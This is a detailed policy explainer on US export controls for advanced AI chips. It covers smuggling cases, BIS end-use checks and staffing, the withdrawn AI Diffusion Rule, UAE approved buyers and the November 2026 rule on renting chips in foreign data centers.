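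Nvidia's better argument is that smuggled machines are a bad purchase because it does not service or support them. In a statement to Axios (*AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, 2026), it called diversion "a losing proposition across the board". The lack of support does make the machines less valuable to buyers, but according to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so Chinese buyers evidently think they are worth having. The premium also weakens Nvidia's claim that Huawei's progress leaves Chinese companies with no need to smuggle.

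The critics' case also has weak points. Most of the alleged volume remains unproven in court, and nobody knows what fraction of smuggling goes undetected. Still, the low end of Epoch AI's range is 290,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia has published no estimate of its own.

### What the law allowed and what enforcement missed

In every US case the final shipment to China was already illegal, so in that sense the failures were in enforcement, and some were obvious. Super Micro's auditors counted replica servers. Nvidia and Super Micro often left site checks to local salespeople, who had a reason to want the sale. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. Lui was arrested almost two years after his alleged shipments ended in 2024. After the Super Micro indictment, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington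 think tank, published a brief titled *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026).

US law made the smuggling easy to hide. Until November 19, 2026, a seller needed no license to send covered AI chips to an ordinary buyer in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. BIS therefore had no application to examine and no occasion to ask how a young company in Bangkok would power $2.5 billion of servers. Only sellers had a duty to ask, and the rules let them accept a customer's word unless something looked wrong. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was not enforced, would have required licenses for much of this trade. US law is also of little use once the chips reach China, where selling them is legal and smugglers can therefore advertise openly.

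BIS now requires licenses for those three countries, which should make it harder to invent a buyer like OBON. The requirement does less to stop Hsu's method, because someone who describes processors as ordinary computer equipment does not apply for a license. Smugglers can also choose a different country. The Taiwanese group declared Japan as the destination for its last 56 servers, and US rules still require no license for an ordinary buyer there.

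## Checking buyers: inspections, approved buyers and the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS can look into a buyer before any chips leave only if the sale needs a license. Otherwise, officials can only visit the buyer afterward. In the Super Micro case, a Commerce Department officer on such a visit was allegedly shown replica servers. Instead of inspecting buyers one sale at a time, BIS can approve some of them in advance and let sellers supply them freely. The AI Diffusion Rule would have applied that approach to most of the world, but BIS dropped it two days before companies had to comply.

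### How an inspection works

BIS calls its inspections end-use checks. In a pre-license check, an official visits the buyer before shipment to see whether it is a real business that BIS can trust with the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after delivery to confirm that the buyer still has the goods and uses them as intended.

According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks connected with Russia and Belarus, an export compliance specialist first searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky sales, including sales that needed no license, and proposes a check. If a supervisor approves it, the specialist tries to get the license and its conditions, the invoice and the shipping documents from the exporter, along with pictures and technical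 specifications of the product if possible.

An export control officer, usually stationed at a US embassy or consulate, then visits the site, accounts for the goods and collects evidence. Special agents and visiting teams carry out some of the checks. The officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision:

- Favorable means that the buyer is complying fully, and BIS does nothing more.
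- Unfavorable means that the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to someone else. The specialist must put the parties on an internal Watch List, which flags them for closer screening in future license applications, and open a lead for investigators.
- Unverified means that the officer could not complete the check. The specialist must again use the Watch List, and may nominate the company for the Unverified List, which BIS publishes.

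An officer inspecting AI servers has to do more than count them. One simple test is to ask the operator to switch them on, which would expose replicas that don't work. A careful smuggler could still borrow real servers for the inspection, so the officer also needs serial numbers from the seller to compare with those of the machines on the racks.

### When the inspector can't get in

American officers have no legal power to enter a warehouse in Malaysia or a laboratory in China. They need the company to let them in and the host government to permit the visit, and they arrange both through the embassy. A government can therefore block a check just by being slow to schedule it.

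Members of Congress raised this problem with David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, at a hearing in February 2026. According to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*, he said he had "not yet seen evidence" that China was blocking requests for long periods, but agreed that a year's delay would be unreasonable.

Under a policy announced in October 2022, BIS can put a company on the Unverified List if the company's government prevents a check for 60 days, and after another 60 days it can start the process of moving the company to the Entity List. A company on the Unverified List cannot receive goods under license exceptions, and it must sign a statement about its use of the goods before a seller may ship it items that need no license. The policy gives Chinese companies a reason to press their government for access, but it can also punish a company that would have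 welcomed the inspector.

BIS has often failed to follow up on its own checks. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023 officers made 676 checks connected with Russia and Belarus, and rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Of the 94 unverified cases, 15 never led to a Watch List entry and another 23 took more than a year to lead to one. Only eight led to a company being added to the Unverified List. One company had ignored the request for a check and had no office in Hong Kong, although the paperwork listed one there. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, but nobody made the nomination, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

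### A dozen officers for 73 countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of them, or roughly 1,620. Axios (2025) reported that BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025, or about 135 checks per officer. At the February 2026 hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove put the number of officers at 11.

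Of the 1,840 end-use checks, only 54 were pre-license checks, and the other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it visited a buyer in advance for roughly one application in 565.

BIS does not break these totals down by product, so the share of AI servers that it checks is unknown. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. At eight per server, they would fill 17,000 servers, more than nine times the number of post-shipment verifications that BIS made that year for all products. However, one visit can cover a whole data center, so the number of large buyers is a better measure of BIS's workload than the number of servers.

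In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification, or about one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The rate for sensitive goods is probably higher, because the total includes all exports, most of which BIS has little reason to inspect.

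The auditors also found that officers had never carried out 23 of the 642 verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong over five years. Those 23 concerned $1.75 million of goods. Another 76 had stayed open past the deadline for closing them, which is five or ten days after the officer reports, and half of those had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The agency objected to the finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement, but it accepted both of the auditors' recommendations.

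More officers would not fix the way BIS chooses its targets. Specialists search millions of shipping records largely by hand. In the Russia audit, one specialist looked at the past 12 months of sales and another at the past five years. None of the specialists had done a risk assessment, and most did not know about or use the agency's main document on priorities.

That weakness matters a lot for AI chips, because the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for most of the alleged diversion. A specialist who ranked foreign importers by the value of their Nvidia hardware would have put Megaspeed and Super Micro's buyer near the top, and a few early visits might have been more useful than hundreds of routine ones. BIS did not inspect Super Micro's buyer until months after the servers had allegedly gone to China.

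### Approving a buyer once

Under the validated end-user program, which dates from 2007, the government vets a company once, and sellers may then ship it specified products without individual licenses. BIS extended the program to data centers in the fall of 2024. Approval required the agreement of the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, according to Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*. The United States could also ask the host government for security assurances and an agreement to allow on-site inspections.

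Under this arrangement, the host country's government agrees to inspections before the chips arrive, while it still has an incentive to agree. A buyer that later refuses a visit can lose its approval and its supply of chips. Vetting one operator thoroughly also takes less work than judging each of its orders, but a mistake in the vetting affects every later shipment.

The US government can withdraw a buyer's approval when it chooses. PolicyRisk's *US Revokes Export Green Lights for Key Chinese Chip Giants* describes how BIS removed the Chinese operations of Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix from the validated end-user list for China in 2025. BIS called the arrangement a loophole because it had let chip-making equipment reach foreign-owned plants in China without licenses. BIS now requires licenses and uses them to limit the plants' capacity and level of technology.

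### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office, in January 2025. The rule required a license to send the most powerful chips, those in entry 3A090.a, and the computers containing them to any country. Exceptions, quotas and approved buyers would then have let most ordinary trade through. A legal summary on Mondaq sorts the countries into three tiers:

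| Tier | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies and partners, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No license for buyers whose headquarters and parent were also in the group |
| 2 | Most of the world, including Malaysia, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | License needed, except for small orders and approved buyers |
| 3 | China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries | Sales almost entirely prohibited |

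The new part was Tier 2, where BIS would have reviewed license applications with a presumption of approval until a country reached its cap. The default cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s.

Any one buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license, according to another summary on Mondaq. These small orders did not count toward the cap, which applied to licenses.

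A Malaysian hospital buying 200 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 3.2 million, would have needed no license. A Malaysian cloud company buying 10,000 would have needed one, and its order would have used about a fifth of the national cap. Five such orders would have slightly exceeded the cap.

Larger operators could apply to become approved buyers through the data center program, which BIS split in two. Universal validated end users had to be companies from the United States or certain allied countries. One approval would have let them build data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, provided they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. National validated end users could come from anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, and their approval would have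 covered specified places, up to a specified scale. Both kinds of buyer had to meet security conditions and report to BIS.

An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the country's default cap. It could have kept up to 250,000 outside the allied group, spread over at least four countries. The percentages were meant to keep most of the largest companies' computing power in the United States and allied countries, however quickly those companies grew.

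The rule also required licenses for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced unpublished AI models, those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

### Why BIS dropped it

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies would have had to comply with most of it two days later. The Commerce Department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

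Nvidia criticized the rule as soon as it appeared, saying in a blog post that it "would do nothing to enhance US security" and would weaken American competitiveness (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Chip makers and foreign governments argued that quotas would push countries toward Chinese suppliers. Microsoft president Brad Smith told senators that the rule sent a message to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI.

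The European Union complained more specifically that the rule divided its single market, with ten of its 27 members in Tier 1 and the other 17, including Poland, facing quotas. A European Commission spokesman said that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, and that EU countries were an economic opportunity and not a security risk. The United States could have met the EU's objection by moving the other 17 members into Tier 1 and keeping the rest of the system.

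BIS intended the rule to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and to give countries and companies access to it if they accepted safety and security conditions, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The later criminal cases make the first aim look more reasonable. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case allegedly ordered servers that Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the default cap for an entire Tier 2 country. Under the rule, BIS would have had to examine the buyer, and even a buyer with perfect paperwork could not have received that many chips under ordinary licenses.

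The rule would not have stopped other schemes. Taiwan was in Tier 1, so a local buyer like Flying Tiger, whose servers allegedly reached China, would still have needed no license. The rule would also have done little to stop Alan Hsu, whose paperwork disguised the processors he shipped. Small orders were exempt too. At about $28,000 a chip, the price implied by Hsu's plea agreement, a shell company in a Tier 2 country could have bought some $48 million of processors a year without a license, and a smuggler could have set up ten such companies.

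A cap also restricts honest buyers. Thailand or Malaysia might have used up its allowance on ordinary commercial data centers and then had to negotiate with Washington for more. Defenders could say this gave the United States useful bargaining power, because it could trade chips for better local enforcement. Critics saw it as a reason for countries to find another supplier. The rule never applied, so there is no record to show which effect would have been stronger.

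### The long wait for a replacement

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS announced that it would not enforce it, which confused exporters, according to a legal note on Mondaq. The rule had moved the headquarters test for the strongest chips out of section 744.23 and into the new worldwide license requirement, so lawyers could not be sure whether the test still applied. BIS guidance of May 31, 2026, confirmed that sellers still needed licenses for companies based in arms-embargoed countries, wherever those companies operated.

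BIS drafted a replacement early in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes requirements that grew with the size of the order. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 processors would have qualified for quick approval. Buyers of more than that would have had to get clearance before applying, disclose how they used their data centers, and admit American inspectors. An organization that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would probably have needed its government to negotiate with Washington, and would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. The administration withdrew the draft in March without explanation. A US official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage.

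The order-size system would have made inspections a condition of buying instead of something to request after the sale. The investment requirement had less to do with preventing diversion. The Saudi and Emirati licenses reportedly included a similar requirement to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for each dollar spent at home.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, it had planned to do so by September 30, the end of fiscal year 2026. The November rule removed the worldwide license requirement, the small-order exception, the exception for allies, the control on model weights and the data center version of the validated end-user program. In place of the tiers, BIS added a license requirement for five countries that it considers likely routes for diversion.

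The new control on rented computing is stricter than the Diffusion Rule in at least one respect, its threshold. The Diffusion Rule let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year as a small order. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the new control applies from 12 million TPP, less than half as much, so it will probably affect more companies.

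### Approved buyers in the Emirates

BIS still approves buyers in advance in the United Arab Emirates, under a rule that took effect on July 10. The rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the country from group D:4 to group A:5, which includes close US allies. That change alone would have ended the license requirement that BIS was enforcing for AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the Emirates and exempted a list of approved users.

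| Approved users | Terms |
|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | No end date; state-owned companies and contractors not included |
| G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Core42, its cloud business | Approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No end date |

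A sale is exempt only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list, though a distributor in the middle doesn't have to be. For example, a dealer needs no license to send 5,000 H100s to Microsoft's data center in Abu Dhabi for Microsoft's own use, but would need one if the chips were for a local bank that is not on the list. Approved companies must still follow the rules on end uses and end users, so they cannot pass chips to a Chinese-owned firm without a license.

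Unusually, G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their approval if they do not "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. BIS did not explain in its notice what becoming a US company would involve. It also said it intended to look favorably on license applications for chips and servers involving MGX, an Emirati investment company that is not on the list.

Other companies can apply. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers an applicant's track record and its ability to comply. The process is quicker than the data center program was, and the Departments of Defense and Energy no longer have a formal say.

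The Emirati list also lacks the Diffusion Rule's limits. That rule would have let a universal approved buyer keep no more than 7 percent of its chips in the Emirates, but the July rule does not cap what G42 or Microsoft may receive there. Licenses for the Middle East have usually barred Chinese companies from using the chips, in person or over a network. Sales without a license carry no such conditions, though the general rules on Chinese users still apply and the United States may have written conditions into its separate agreement with the Emirates.

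BIS says the arrangement rewards the United Arab Emirates for being a close military partner with effective export controls of its own. BIS has an export control officer stationed there and says it works with local authorities to stop diversion. But the country is also a major shipping hub, as BIS acknowledges, so goods can leave it easily. One officer cannot monitor a national data center industry, so the arrangement will work only if the approved companies police themselves.

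### More officers, rewards and visits by the seller

The Trump administration has asked Congress to nearly double BIS's budget, from $235 million in fiscal year 2026 to $450 million in 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The request would pay for 40 more export control officers abroad, after an earlier plan to raise the number from 12 to 30. If each new officer made 135 checks a year, they would add 5,400 checks, nearly three times the 2025 total.

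Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* says a funding request would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Enforcement had $87 million in fiscal year 2025, according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*.

Members of both parties support adding officers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to fund more officers and modernize the agency's computer systems. In June, Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, proposed an Export Controls Enforcement Act on end-use checks (Kamlager-Dove (2026) is the text of her amendment). The computer systems may matter as much as the officers. BIS told its auditors that it had no plans to add automatic reminders about overdue checks to its current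 case system, because it intends to replace the system.

GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the agency's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose by only 45 percent, from 403 to 585.

Peters has also asked for heavier penalties. The maximum civil fine is now about $374,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater, and he suggested starting at four times the value. He also wants to extend the time limit for bringing a case from five years to ten, which would help with schemes that investigators discover late.

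The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines the government collects because of their information. A whistleblower whose tip led to a penalty like the $95 million that BIS imposed on the software company Cadence in 2025 would receive between $9.5 million and $28.5 million.

Rewards for whistleblowers suit server smuggling because it involves many people, from the workers who relabel boxes to those who set up replica servers. An inspector sees a site for a few hours, after the buyer has had notice, while these people know what happened on the other days. But a reward that depends on a fine is worth little if the guilty company is a shell with no assets. Employees of large manufacturers and distributors would have a stronger incentive to report, because those companies can pay fines.

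Sellers can also send their own inspectors. The compliance measures that Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 include site visits, which its press release said it would "continue", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia staff had already inspected Megaspeed and Flying Tiger. The new measures are mostly internal. A vice president for global intelligence and national security will lead a team that assesses the risks of products and customers, and the chief security officer will report directly to Jensen Huang.

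A seller has an advantage over a US official in inspecting buyers. It can write a right of inspection into the sales contract, stop deliveries if the buyer refuses, and visit without an embassy's help. But it also wants more orders, which gives it a reason to overlook violations. In the Taiwanese case, the manager accused of hiding the truth from inspectors worked for Nvidia.

According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, Nvidia has not disclosed what will happen to customers who do not comply with its checks. It could announce now that it will halt deliveries to any customer that refuses a visit like those at Megaspeed, and that it will report the refusal to BIS. Neither step would need a new law.

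## The November 2026 rule on renting chips in foreign data centers

A company in Hangzhou can rent chips in a Malaysian data center and use them over the internet without taking delivery of any hardware, so an inspector could count every server there and still not learn who is using them. Since November 19, 2026, the larger deals of this kind have needed a US license. BIS made the change in an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while the agency collects comments.

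### How a barred buyer could rent

After the United States cut China off from the best AI chips, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of those chips. The National Law Review (2026) attributes this partly to smuggling but mostly to data centers that companies built there to serve China remotely. Many of the operators are "neoclouds", cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

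Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials are investigating for diversion, is one of them. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rented 18 megawatts from the landlord DayOne, according to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*. At 1,500 watts per chip, including cooling, that is enough for 12,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had reserved 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed, according to ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*. That is enough for about 45,600 B200s.

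The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia. An Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore also provided financing, and Speedmatrix pledged its computer equipment as collateral, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). If these reports are right, Alibaba helped pay for and used servers that it did not own and could not lawfully buy. Megaspeed has denied renting computing power to Chinese companies. YTL Power, which owns the Johor site, says it supplies only space, power, cooling and connections.

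BIS said in an advisory opinion in January 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was outside its rules, according to law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned, in a passage quoted by WilmerHale, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The headquarters test of October 2023 required a license to supply covered AI chips "for an entity" based in China but did not mention rented computing.

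In May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also issued guidance on data centers. It warned that sellers might need a license if they knew that chips would train AI models for a Chinese company, for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also advised exporters to check data centers above 10 megawatts more closely. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training, so a Chinese online retailer or game company still seemed free to rent chips abroad.

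The arguments for leaving rental unrestricted were that rented chips stay in a friendly country, the money goes to American suppliers and their partners, and an operator can quickly cut off a customer, which is impossible with a server in China. But a customer can copy a trained model's weights to China, and cutting off its access afterward does not recover them.

### The terms of section 744.24

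The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to supply covered AI chips to a foreign data center if the seller knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group.

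The control applies to covered AI chips and to associated software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory (3A090.c). It covers data centers anywhere outside the United States, and WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for those run by American companies. A Microsoft data center in Ireland is covered, for example.

BIS also stopped resellers from avoiding the controls by selling Nvidia chips inside foreign-made servers. Resellers who know of a prohibited use can't rely on the de minimis rule, which exempts foreign-made products with a small share of American content.

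The rule is aimed at China, but it also covers customers from the other countries on the list of arms-embargoed countries, such as a Cambodian bank or a Venezuelan oil company. The list has 24 members, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten.

BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not said what factors it will consider.

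### Twelve million TPP in hardware

BIS did not translate the threshold into numbers of chips. The National Law Review did, and its figures for each product give these limits:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most that stay within the limit | Their total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 chips | 11.98 million |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 chips | 11.99 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 chips | 11.99 million |
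| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 chips | 11.99 million |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 4 racks | 10.37 million |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 3 racks | 11.66 million |

The total crosses the threshold at 758 H100s (12,000,656) or five GB200 racks (12.96 million). The control counts the computing power that covered companies get, so it doesn't apply to a data center with 100,000 chips and no such customers.

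The limit is low when measured in electricity. 334 B200s draw about half a megawatt, at 1,500 watts each. The 10 megawatts in the May 2025 guidance would run about 6,700 of them, which total 240 million TPP, or 20 times the new threshold. The 12,000 B200s that could have fit in Speedmatrix's space at DayOne total 432 million TPP.

But TPP measures only speed, not how long a customer keeps the chips. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A Chinese developer could rent 757 H100s without triggering the control and use that much chip time in about five months. V3 is old by the standards of late 2026, but a customer with enough time can still do substantial work below the limit.

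### One site or several

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which it defines as sites whose network lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The definition, quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026), includes purely digital links.

Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Jakarta. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold if the two run separately. If the operator's software can spread one job over both sites, they count as linked, and the operator needs a license because the total is 15.8 million. An operator can therefore come to need a license just by improving its network.

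A customer can also split its order among unrelated operators. Fourteen operators could each rent it 757 H100s, almost 10,600 in all, without any of them crossing the threshold. Splitting the order would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and a network good enough for that would probably make the sites count as linked. It is much less of a problem for running a finished model, since each site can serve its own users. BIS wrote that it wanted to limit computing power for both training and running advanced models, but the linking test is much more effective at limiting training.

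The rule does not clearly settle whether to add up the computing power that unrelated Chinese companies rent at the same site, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If two such companies rent 400 H100s each, each gets 6.3 million TPP, for a total of 12.7 million. A cautious operator will add the two amounts. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing that serves covered customers separate from the rest.

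### Customers of customers, and the duty to ask

The control also covers indirect access. BIS says in the rule's preamble that the control still applies when a data center's customer is not covered but trains models for a covered company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. For example, if a Dutch firm rents 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt to train a model for a carmaker in Shenzhen, the data center is providing computing power to the carmaker.

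Providing models is by far the broadest of these. Read literally, it could include a Dutch firm that sells the same chatbot to thousands of businesses, if one of them is a Cambodian bank. An operator would then have trouble working out how much of the firm's computing counts toward the 12 million.

To show that it lacked knowledge, a seller must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers and be able to provide it. Those checks must cover whether people or companies in the covered countries own or control a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS says it wants to keep companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

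The license requirement still depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singapore company owned by individuals in Shanghai would therefore show up in the checks but not necessarily be a covered customer. Lawyers disagree about this. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the trigger as including companies owned or controlled by people in the covered countries.

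If a data center can't or won't give enough information, the seller has a red flag, and BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. Under the general rules, by contrast, a seller who hears nothing suspicious can go ahead. If the California dealer's Frankfurt customer replies that its client list is confidential, the dealer must get a better answer, apply for a license or drop the sale.

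A data center operator that lies is better off than one that provides no information. If it sends the dealer a false screening policy and customer list, the dealer has met its duty unless something in them looks wrong. The Super Micro case allegedly involved false end-user documents of this kind.

### Chips already in place

Most of the chips that Chinese companies rent were installed before the rule existed. BIS applies the rule to them by treating a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. If a Malaysian operator imported 2,000 H100s for local customers and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a license, even though the chips stay where they are and no one sells them. This applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original import. Sellers who ship without a license must warn the recipient of this in writing,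 so later owners will find it hard to claim they didn't know.

Data centers that were already serving covered companies on a large scale have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. A pending application is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that this part of the rule refers to a "significant volume" of computing without defining it, though BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. Data centers that continue without a license will "face future export restrictions". BIS has not explained what happens to a data center that applies in December and is still waiting in late February.

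The license requirement does not apply to a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks or suggests products, services or content to users. BIS says such systems don't pose the same security threat. The exemption suits online retailers and social media companies, including some large Chinese tenants. A Chinese shopping site could rent 5,000 H100s in Tokyo to recommend shoes to its customers. But a system loses the exemption if it does anything else, such as writing product descriptions or generating pictures, and in late 2026 many shopping sites want software that both recommends products and generates content.

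The supplier has to report the customer, the amount of computing and the checks it made. These reports let BIS see where the exempt clusters are, but the same chips can switch within a day from ranking products for an online store to training a language model, and the operator may be unable to tell which they are doing.

Katten found that the regulation's text and preamble conflict on recommender systems. The text exempts them, while the preamble requires operators that serve them to have a license after 90 days. The firm advises anyone who plans to rely on the exemption to confirm first that it is available.

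### Five countries where every buyer counts

The rule also requires a license, based on destination alone, to send covered AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to be routes for diversion. This brings the total to about 45 countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

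The license requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips, whether or not it will rent them out. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian hospital could have bought 200 H100s without a license, but now it needs one. BIS reviews these applications case by case, while most applications for Saudi Arabia get a presumption of approval, so the written policy is now more favorable to a Saudi buyer than to one in Singapore.

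Buyers with headquarters in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. A dealer can ship 10,000 H100s to an American cloud company's site in Johor without a license, but needs one to ship them to a Malaysian competitor nearby. The exception is based on the assumption that American companies are less likely to divert chips, or at least easier to punish. Hao Global, the dormant Houston company whose owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, was also American, although it bought its chips inside the United States.

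The exemption applies only to the destination rule. An American company in Johor that rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer still needs a license under section 744.24, as any other company would.

BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, more license requirements, a lower status in the US export control system, or Entity List designations for those involved. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists import restrictions among the measures aimed at particular countries, which would extend the dispute well beyond chips.

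### Was it already illegal?

BIS also now says that the headquarters test in section 744.23, in force since November 2023, already covered some rented computing. In its view, chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company buys them or is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end ...". It says companies that have broken this requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure".

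The two controls catch different deals. A Chinese customer could rent H100s in several ways:

| Data center | Rented to the Chinese customer | § 744.23, as BIS reads it | § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s | 600 (100%) | License needed | Below threshold |
| 20,000 H100s | 700 (3.5%) | Below half | Below threshold |
| 20,000 H100s | 9,000 (45%) | Below half | License needed |
| 20,000 H100s | 15,000 (75%) | License needed | License needed |

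The 50 percent in the table is a share of the whole data center. Steptoe says the test applies to the main user of the item, and asks whether Chinese customers can still rent "bare-metal" servers, where one customer has a physical machine to itself. A customer with 100 bare-metal H100s in the larger data center uses 0.5 percent of the site but all of the servers it rents. If the test applies to the servers rather than the site, a very common kind of rental has needed a license for three years.

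BIS has some support for its reading. It said in 2023 that the headquarters test was meant to stop barred companies from training AI models on cloud servers abroad. And when a neocloud buys servers that one Chinese customer finances and uses almost entirely, it is natural to say the neocloud bought them "for" that customer.

But in the same rulemaking BIS left the wider question of rented computing open. Its 2009 and 2014 opinions were still in place, and its May 2025 guidance focused on weapons and military intelligence. An operator reading these documents would have had no reason to expect a 50 percent test. The National Law Review calls the new position retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. Even if BIS's reading of the words is defensible, heavy penalties would be hard to justify for companies that followed the agency's published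 advice.

BIS has five years to bring a case, so it can act on a sale from November 2023 until late 2028. The fine can be twice the value of the transaction, or $56 million for a thousand H100s at $28,000 each. An operator that applies for a license to keep a Chinese customer may in effect be admitting to three years of violations. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before making any disclosure, and some operators will probably conclude that it is safer to drop the customer and say nothing, which would deprive BIS of the information it asked for.

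### Whether the statute covers services

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology, but renting out a computer is a service. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

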